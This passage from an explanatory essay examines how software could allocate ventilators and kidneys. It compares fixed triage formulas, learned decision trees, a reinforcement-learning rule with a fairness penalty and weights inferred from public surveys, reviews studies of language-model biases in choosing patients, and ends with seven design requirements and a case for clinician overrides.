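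Enforcement has also become less certain. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the Section 1557 regulation that dealt with gender identity but left the requirements for decision tools in place.

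## Specifying objectives for systems that allocate on their own

The triage rules of 2020 left many decisions to hospital staff during the emergency. In Massachusetts, triage officers estimated missing values, doctors judged whether a patient was improving, and hospital leaders chose twice a day how far down the list treatment would go. Software that ranks patients and also assigns the ventilators needs rules for each of these decisions before the first patient arrives. If the designers overlook a decision, the software still makes it, as Stanford's formula did when it gave residents zero points for a blank location.

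Automation also removes the people who might notice a strange result in time. Designers can, however, test a program on thousands of past patients before anyone depends on it. States could have tested their paper rules this way too, but their guidelines did not mention doing so.

Kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, already depend on software. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, explain that exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms because finding the best set of swaps is too complex for a person. They add that a moral decision may also be left to a computer because a person would be too slow, or because each decision is too small to be worth a person's time. None of these reasons fits ventilators well, since a nurse could add up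 the points, Massachusetts allowed 90 minutes for an assessment, and every decision was grave. The better argument for automating ventilator triage is that it saves staff time in a crisis and applies the rule consistently.

### Fixed formulas

The simplest way to give software an objective is to program the triage points into it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) programmed two formulas like those states used. One sorted patients into New York's SOFA bands and broke ties by lottery. The other, modelled on the Maryland and Pennsylvania rules, gave 1 to 4 points for SOFA and 3 more for severe long-term illness, and broke ties by age band.

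A simulation compared New York's bands, the multi-part formula and a lottery on 5,271 intensive care admissions from October 2021 to January 2023. All these patients had received ventilators, and the simulation assumed that anyone refused one would have died. With 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85, New York's bands saved 80.9 per cent of the patients who would have lived without a shortage. The multi-part formula saved 82.0 per cent and the lottery 75.2 per cent.

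The value judgements in such a formula are in the points and the tie-breaker. A patient's family can recalculate the score and object to the 3 points for severe illness, but only if the rule is published. Freedman and colleagues note that the weights in kidney exchanges are often opaque and that committees set them ad hoc. The US weights depend on many factors, including which hospital registered the patient and donor. A patient who lost a match for that reason would be unlikely to find out.

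### Rules learned from outcomes

Designers can instead specify what counts as a good or bad outcome and let a program search past records for the rule that produces the best results. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) does this with the records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators in the Bronx in spring 2020. The program produces decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about factors such as a patient's SOFA score and age, with one tree for the first decision and one each for reassessment after 48 and 120 hours. The researchers wanted rules that staff could follow under stress and that the public could debate.

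The program chooses the trees that minimise a total cost, using these settings:

- a survival costs 1 and a death costs 100;
- the cost rises by 10 per cent for each later period on the ventilator;
- if a patient whom the rule excludes survives anyway, the cost is 1.5 times as high;
- if a patient whom the rule excludes dies, the cost is divided by 1.5.

The last setting assigns a penalty of 67 to the death of a patient refused a ventilator at the start, and 121 to a death after more than 120 hours on one. This creates a cut-off that nobody wrote down. If refusal always means death and later reassessment is ignored, refusing a patient who would need the ventilator for more than 120 hours has the lower expected penalty when the chance of survival is below about 45 per cent. For a patient who would need it for less than 48 hours, the threshold is about 34 per cent. A family could follow the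 tree to the question that led to refusal, but would find the reason for that question only in the penalty settings.

In simulated shortages, the trees led to up to 25 per cent fewer excess deaths than New York's rule or first-come, first-served. They also excluded fewer patients than New York's rule. Total deaths changed little over a wide range of cost settings, although different patients may have died under different settings. The simulated patients came from the same 807 records used to build the trees, so the test favoured the trees.

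Li and colleagues tested a tree rule of this kind on their own, later patients, and it saved 76.2 per cent of potential survivors, only one percentage point more than the lottery. Their comparison put the tree rule at a disadvantage, because only 12 per cent of the patients in their whole dataset had COVID-19, and the main test did not allow ventilators to be withdrawn, although the tree method relies on reassessment. Still, a rule that worked well in one hospital system in one spring lost most of its advantage elsewhere.

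Li and colleagues' own method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries out many allocations in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Each simulated day, it estimates how much more reward would come from treating each patient than from refusing, and gives the free ventilators to the patients with the largest difference. The researchers trained one version only on survival and ventilator use, and another with an added penalty for unequal allocation between racial and ethnic groups. The table shows the results with 40 ventilators.

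| Rule | Potential survivors saved | Black patients given a ventilator | White patients given a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| New York's SOFA bands | 80.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| Multi-part formula | 82.0% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Learned, no penalty | 84.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Learned, with penalty | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

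Without the penalty, the learned rule saved more lives than any of the formulas but had the widest gap between Black and White patients. Adding it narrowed the gap from 12 points to 3 without reducing survival.

### One objective written out

The reward for each day, in the version with the penalty, is:

reward = survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − λ × D

Deaths include patients who were refused a ventilator. D measures how unequal the allocation has been so far:

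D = the sum, over the groups, of n × ln(n ÷ m)

n is a group's share of the patients who have needed a ventilator, and m is its share of those who got one. D is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The weight λ sets how many points of survival the software gives up to reduce D.

The published formula has a plus sign before λ, which would reward unequal allocation. The software must have subtracted the term, since the gap narrowed in the results. The error is harmless in the paper, but in a working system it would reverse the system's objective.

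An example shows what λ does. Twelve patients need ventilators, but only six are available. The six patients in group X have survival chances of 90, 80, 80, 70, 70 and 40 per cent if treated. The six in group Y have chances of 80, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. Anyone refused a ventilator dies, and within each group the software gives ventilators to the patients with the best chances.

| Ventilators for X and Y | Expected survivors | D | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 5 | Reward if λ = 20 |
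|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 4.7 | 0.294 | **−3.2** | −4.7 | −9.1 |
| 4 and 2 | 4.6 | 0.059 | −3.4 | **−3.7** | −4.6 |
| 3 and 3 | 4.3 | 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | **−4.0** |

The highest reward in each column is in bold. With no penalty, group X gets five ventilators. At λ = 5, one ventilator goes to a group Y patient with a 60 per cent chance instead of a group X patient with a 70 per cent chance. At λ = 20, another goes to a group Y patient with a 40 per cent chance instead of a group X patient with a 70 per cent chance. The allocation changes at λ values of about 0.9 and 10 and stays the same between them. Giving group Y nothing makes D infinite, so even a tiny λ rules that out.

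Li and colleagues set λ to 1,000, which is less extreme than it sounds because D is small when the count includes thousands of patients. At the allocation rates in the version without a penalty, D would be about 0.0014, so the penalty would be 1.4 points a day, less than the 2 points gained by turning one death into a survival. They chose 1,000 because higher values began to reduce survival. At a million, the software would equalize shares with little regard for survival.

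Other value judgements are harder to spot, such as the software's discount of 5 per cent a day on future rewards, which is listed in a table in the paper's appendix. Because of it, survival after 20 days on a ventilator is worth only 0.36 points when treatment starts, and the 20 days of ventilator use subtract 1.3 points. Leaving aside the effect on other patients, treating someone who is certain to survive after 20 days is worth 0.08 points more than refusing treatment, while treating someone who has a 50 per cent chance and needs only five days is worth 0.55 points more. Saving machine time can save other patients, but Utah and Arizona had agreed not to lower anyone's priority for needing more of it, because doing so harms disabled people who recover slowly. Removing the daily ventilator penalty reduced the share of survivors saved by less than one percentage point, so a designer could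 drop it with little loss, but the discount would remain.

The penalty also covers only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients. Unequal treatment of the other 775 patients in the dataset, nearly 7 per cent, would not affect the reward. The penalty does not cover disability or age either. It relies on counts by race, and the patient data include race, so a US hospital using the system would face the same legal risk as the states that gave points for race.

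A patient could look up λ in the paper but could not learn from it why they were refused a ventilator. The ranking comes from a neural network that compares all the patients present, and the researchers trained a separate network for each number of ventilators from 1 to 85. The same patient could therefore rank differently on a day with one more working ventilator.

### Weights learned from the public

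Designers who don't want to choose the weights can infer them from other people's choices. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people online which characteristics should affect who gets a kidney. The most common answers were age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. The researchers then showed another 289 people pairs of imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 choices.

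The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that people choose patient i over patient j is p(i) ÷ (p(i) + p(j)), where p is a patient's score. The program finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
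| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

A score of 1 against 0.236 means that people would choose the healthy 30-year-old about 81 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.236), not that saving that patient matters four times as much. Nobody had asked whether two patients with lower scores should outweigh one with a higher score, so the researchers used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that each gave the maximum number of transplants.

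In simulations of five years of matching, the scores were used only to break ties, yet the top-scoring patients were matched almost twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. The total share matched stayed at about 62 per cent. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly changed the results, so the order of preference matters much more for a tie-breaker than the exact weights.

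The value judgement now lies in choosing whom to ask, which characteristics to show them and how much their answers may decide. The researchers gave age as an example in their first survey, which probably made people more likely to name it. A 70-year-old could read the table of scores and object, but the designers could reply that it reflects what people prefer. Public support did not stop Massachusetts from dropping its age tie-breaker.

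People's answers also change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and repeated six of the cases. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Random slips would largely cancel out across thousands of choices, but changes that come from reflection would not, so designers would have to decide whether the first or the later answer counts. Choices alone don't show whether a change came from a slip or from reflection.

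*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers inferred people's trade-offs between six objectives for heart transplants, then trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly. The resulting policy gave up some life-years to provide more transplants for disadvantaged patients. It achieved 95 per cent of the best possible result as measured by the inferred preferences, but this doesn't show that those preferences were the right objective.

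### Language models choosing between patients

A hospital could also describe the patients to a language model and ask who should get the resource. Nobody would write a weight, so the values would come from the model's training and from how the hospital worded the question. Studies have tried this only in simulations, and several of the models they tested are now old.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with people's answers to kidney cases. The models mostly agreed with people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking. When the two conflicted, people tended to put age first, while many models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose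 the lighter drinker. In effect, these models gave one factor a weight that nothing else could offset, as Massachusetts did with its 4 points for severe illness. Anyone could see that weight in the Massachusetts table, but finding it in the models took many comparisons.

The models' answers also understated how much people disagree. On one set of 14 cases, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of the models' answers. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option.

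Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found the opposite tendency in a different kind of case. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations on pairs of patients who needed a kidney and were identical except that one had harmed their own health, for instance by smoking. Among people, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the other patient. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4 per cent of the time and models without it 24.7 per cent, and most models chose at random. The models held the patient as responsible for the behaviour as people did (an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42), but judged it unfair to allocate on that basis.

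To explain the difference from the earlier study, the researchers point to the cases, in which the patients were otherwise identical. The wording of the random option didn't explain it. The researchers stress that a gap between models and people doesn't show who is right. Many triage planners would agree with the models' choices, since Massachusetts told its officers to ignore anything that didn't affect a patient's benefit. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) also reports that models in a test that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 put equal distribution ahead of patient benefit. That preference would conflict with a hospital's aim of saving the most lives.

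The form of the question also matters. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 choices between two patients, with no option to choose at random. The resources included specialist appointments and places in a home monitoring programme. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, so only social details could affect the choice.

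| Patient's characteristic | Compared with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Major donor to the hospital | not a donor | 32.0% |
| High-status job | hourly or service work | 30.5% |

These figures average over the order in which the patients appeared, which also had a large effect. The model chose the patient listed first 76.6 per cent of the time. Someone might defend extra priority for disadvantaged groups, and the report on UPMC's lottery shows how a hospital can provide it openly, but there is no defence for favouring patients because they were listed first.

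Real patient data don't remove the problem. Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, gave three models records from the US kidney waiting list. When the records omitted blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women disproportionately often, while Gemini 2.0 Pro favoured men. Removing those details also made Gemini choose Black patients less often when it had to pick one person, but rank more of them highly when it had to rank everyone. A programmer who chose between the two tasks for convenience would also affect how Black patients fared.

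A patient could ask the model to explain its choice, but a plausible explanation may not describe what caused it. Repeating the question with one detail changed, such as the patient's race, would be more useful. The patient would need the exact wording and the same version of the model to do this. Gandhi and Balas used a model name that refers to the latest version, so if a hospital did the same, the model's behaviour could change without the hospital doing anything.

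Training a language model on people's choices helps only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy on new decisions from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent. A decision tree, which people can inspect, reached 77.6 per cent after training on the same data, so the language models were no more accurate on this task.

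### Seven requirements

The history of the COVID-19 triage rules suggests several requirements that designers should settle before software allocates anything scarce. None is sufficient on its own.

1. State the aim separately from the proxy. SOFA stood in for the chance of survival, and researchers could show that it overstated Black patients' risk only because they could compare it with deaths. The limit is that nobody sees what would have happened to the patients a rule refuses. In one test, Li and colleagues' learned rule saved 2.1 points more of the potential survivors than the multi-part formula if every refused patient died, but only 0.2 points more if one in ten did.

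2. Publish the weights and what they multiply. Outsiders could only guess how much age counted in Stanford's formula. A bare number such as λ = 1,000 is also uninformative without the scale of D. For a neural network, even the full reward function doesn't explain a particular ranking, and publication can help doctors game a rule.

3. Before use, test the system by group and against a lottery and simple formulas. Massachusetts revised its rule twice without reporting any such test. The comparison with a lottery shows how much the ranking adds. Results may not transfer, though. Favouring the young saved the most lives in Rochester, but in Li and colleagues' data it barely beat the lottery, and it did worse than the lottery when ventilators could change hands daily.

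4. Choose the defaults for missing data deliberately. In Rochester, 7 per cent of ventilator admissions had no score to rank by. Every way of filling such gaps favours someone, and passing the cases to staff is hardest in the crisis that made automation attractive.

5. Decide who may change the cut-off, and record each change. Massachusetts moved the boundary of its top priority group without giving a reason. Software can make such changes automatically as supply varies. There may be good grounds for some of them: *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which the better choice between treating the worst-off first and treating those who benefit most depends on the supply of ventilators and the share of vulnerable patients. But a strict approval process could be too slow when a ward fills overnight.

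6. Let people challenge the rule as well as the arithmetic. Families in Massachusetts could not challenge the formula itself. There is no time for a hearing at the bedside, so organisations that represent patients need a way to object before the system starts work. Even a successful challenge afterwards comes too late for the person who prompted it.

7. Plan for revision. Age predicted deaths better than SOFA in COVID-19 but not in general intensive care, so weights fitted to one emergency can be wrong for the next. Waiting for complete data isn't necessary. Li and colleagues' software saved 83.7 per cent of potential survivors when they trained it on only the first three months of the pandemic, compared with 85.4 per cent with sixteen. But each revision means that similar patients get different treatment in different weeks.

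### The case for judgement

Some people would rather leave the decision to an experienced doctor, because no list of factors covers every patient. A doctor at the bedside can see that a high creatinine level is long-standing, or that a patient is recovering faster than expected from the numbers. Stanford's department heads likewise had information about the residents that the formula lacked. Rigid software would be worse than a rigid paper rule, because nobody would be there to make an exception.

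This is a strong argument for letting people correct facts, but a weaker one for letting them decide, case by case, how much a year of life or a person's age should count. A doctor who judges these things privately is also using weights, which may differ from the next doctor's and which patients can't see. In Boston, for example, nobody could check the forecasts that doctors made instead of using the list of illnesses.

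Language models can take in details that no table includes, but in the studies above, the order of the patients and the form of the question also affected their choices. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, with doctors' decisions about the urgency of 39,375 emergency patients. It concluded that none agreed closely enough with the doctors to work alone, though it supported using them under a clinician's supervision. Newer models may agree more closely, but agreement on urgency would still not settle which of two patients has the stronger claim to a machine they both need.

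A workable compromise is to fix the weights in advance and let a clinician override the result for a stated reason, such as a wrong measurement or a disability that distorts the score. Massachusetts's October 2020 rule did part of this by allowing adjustments for disability and requiring hospitals to document decisions. Overrides need the same scrutiny as the formula. If a hospital records them by race, age and disability, reviewers can see whether exceptions go mostly to patients whose doctors argue hardest for them. Frequent overrides for the same reason would show designers which factor the formula lacks.
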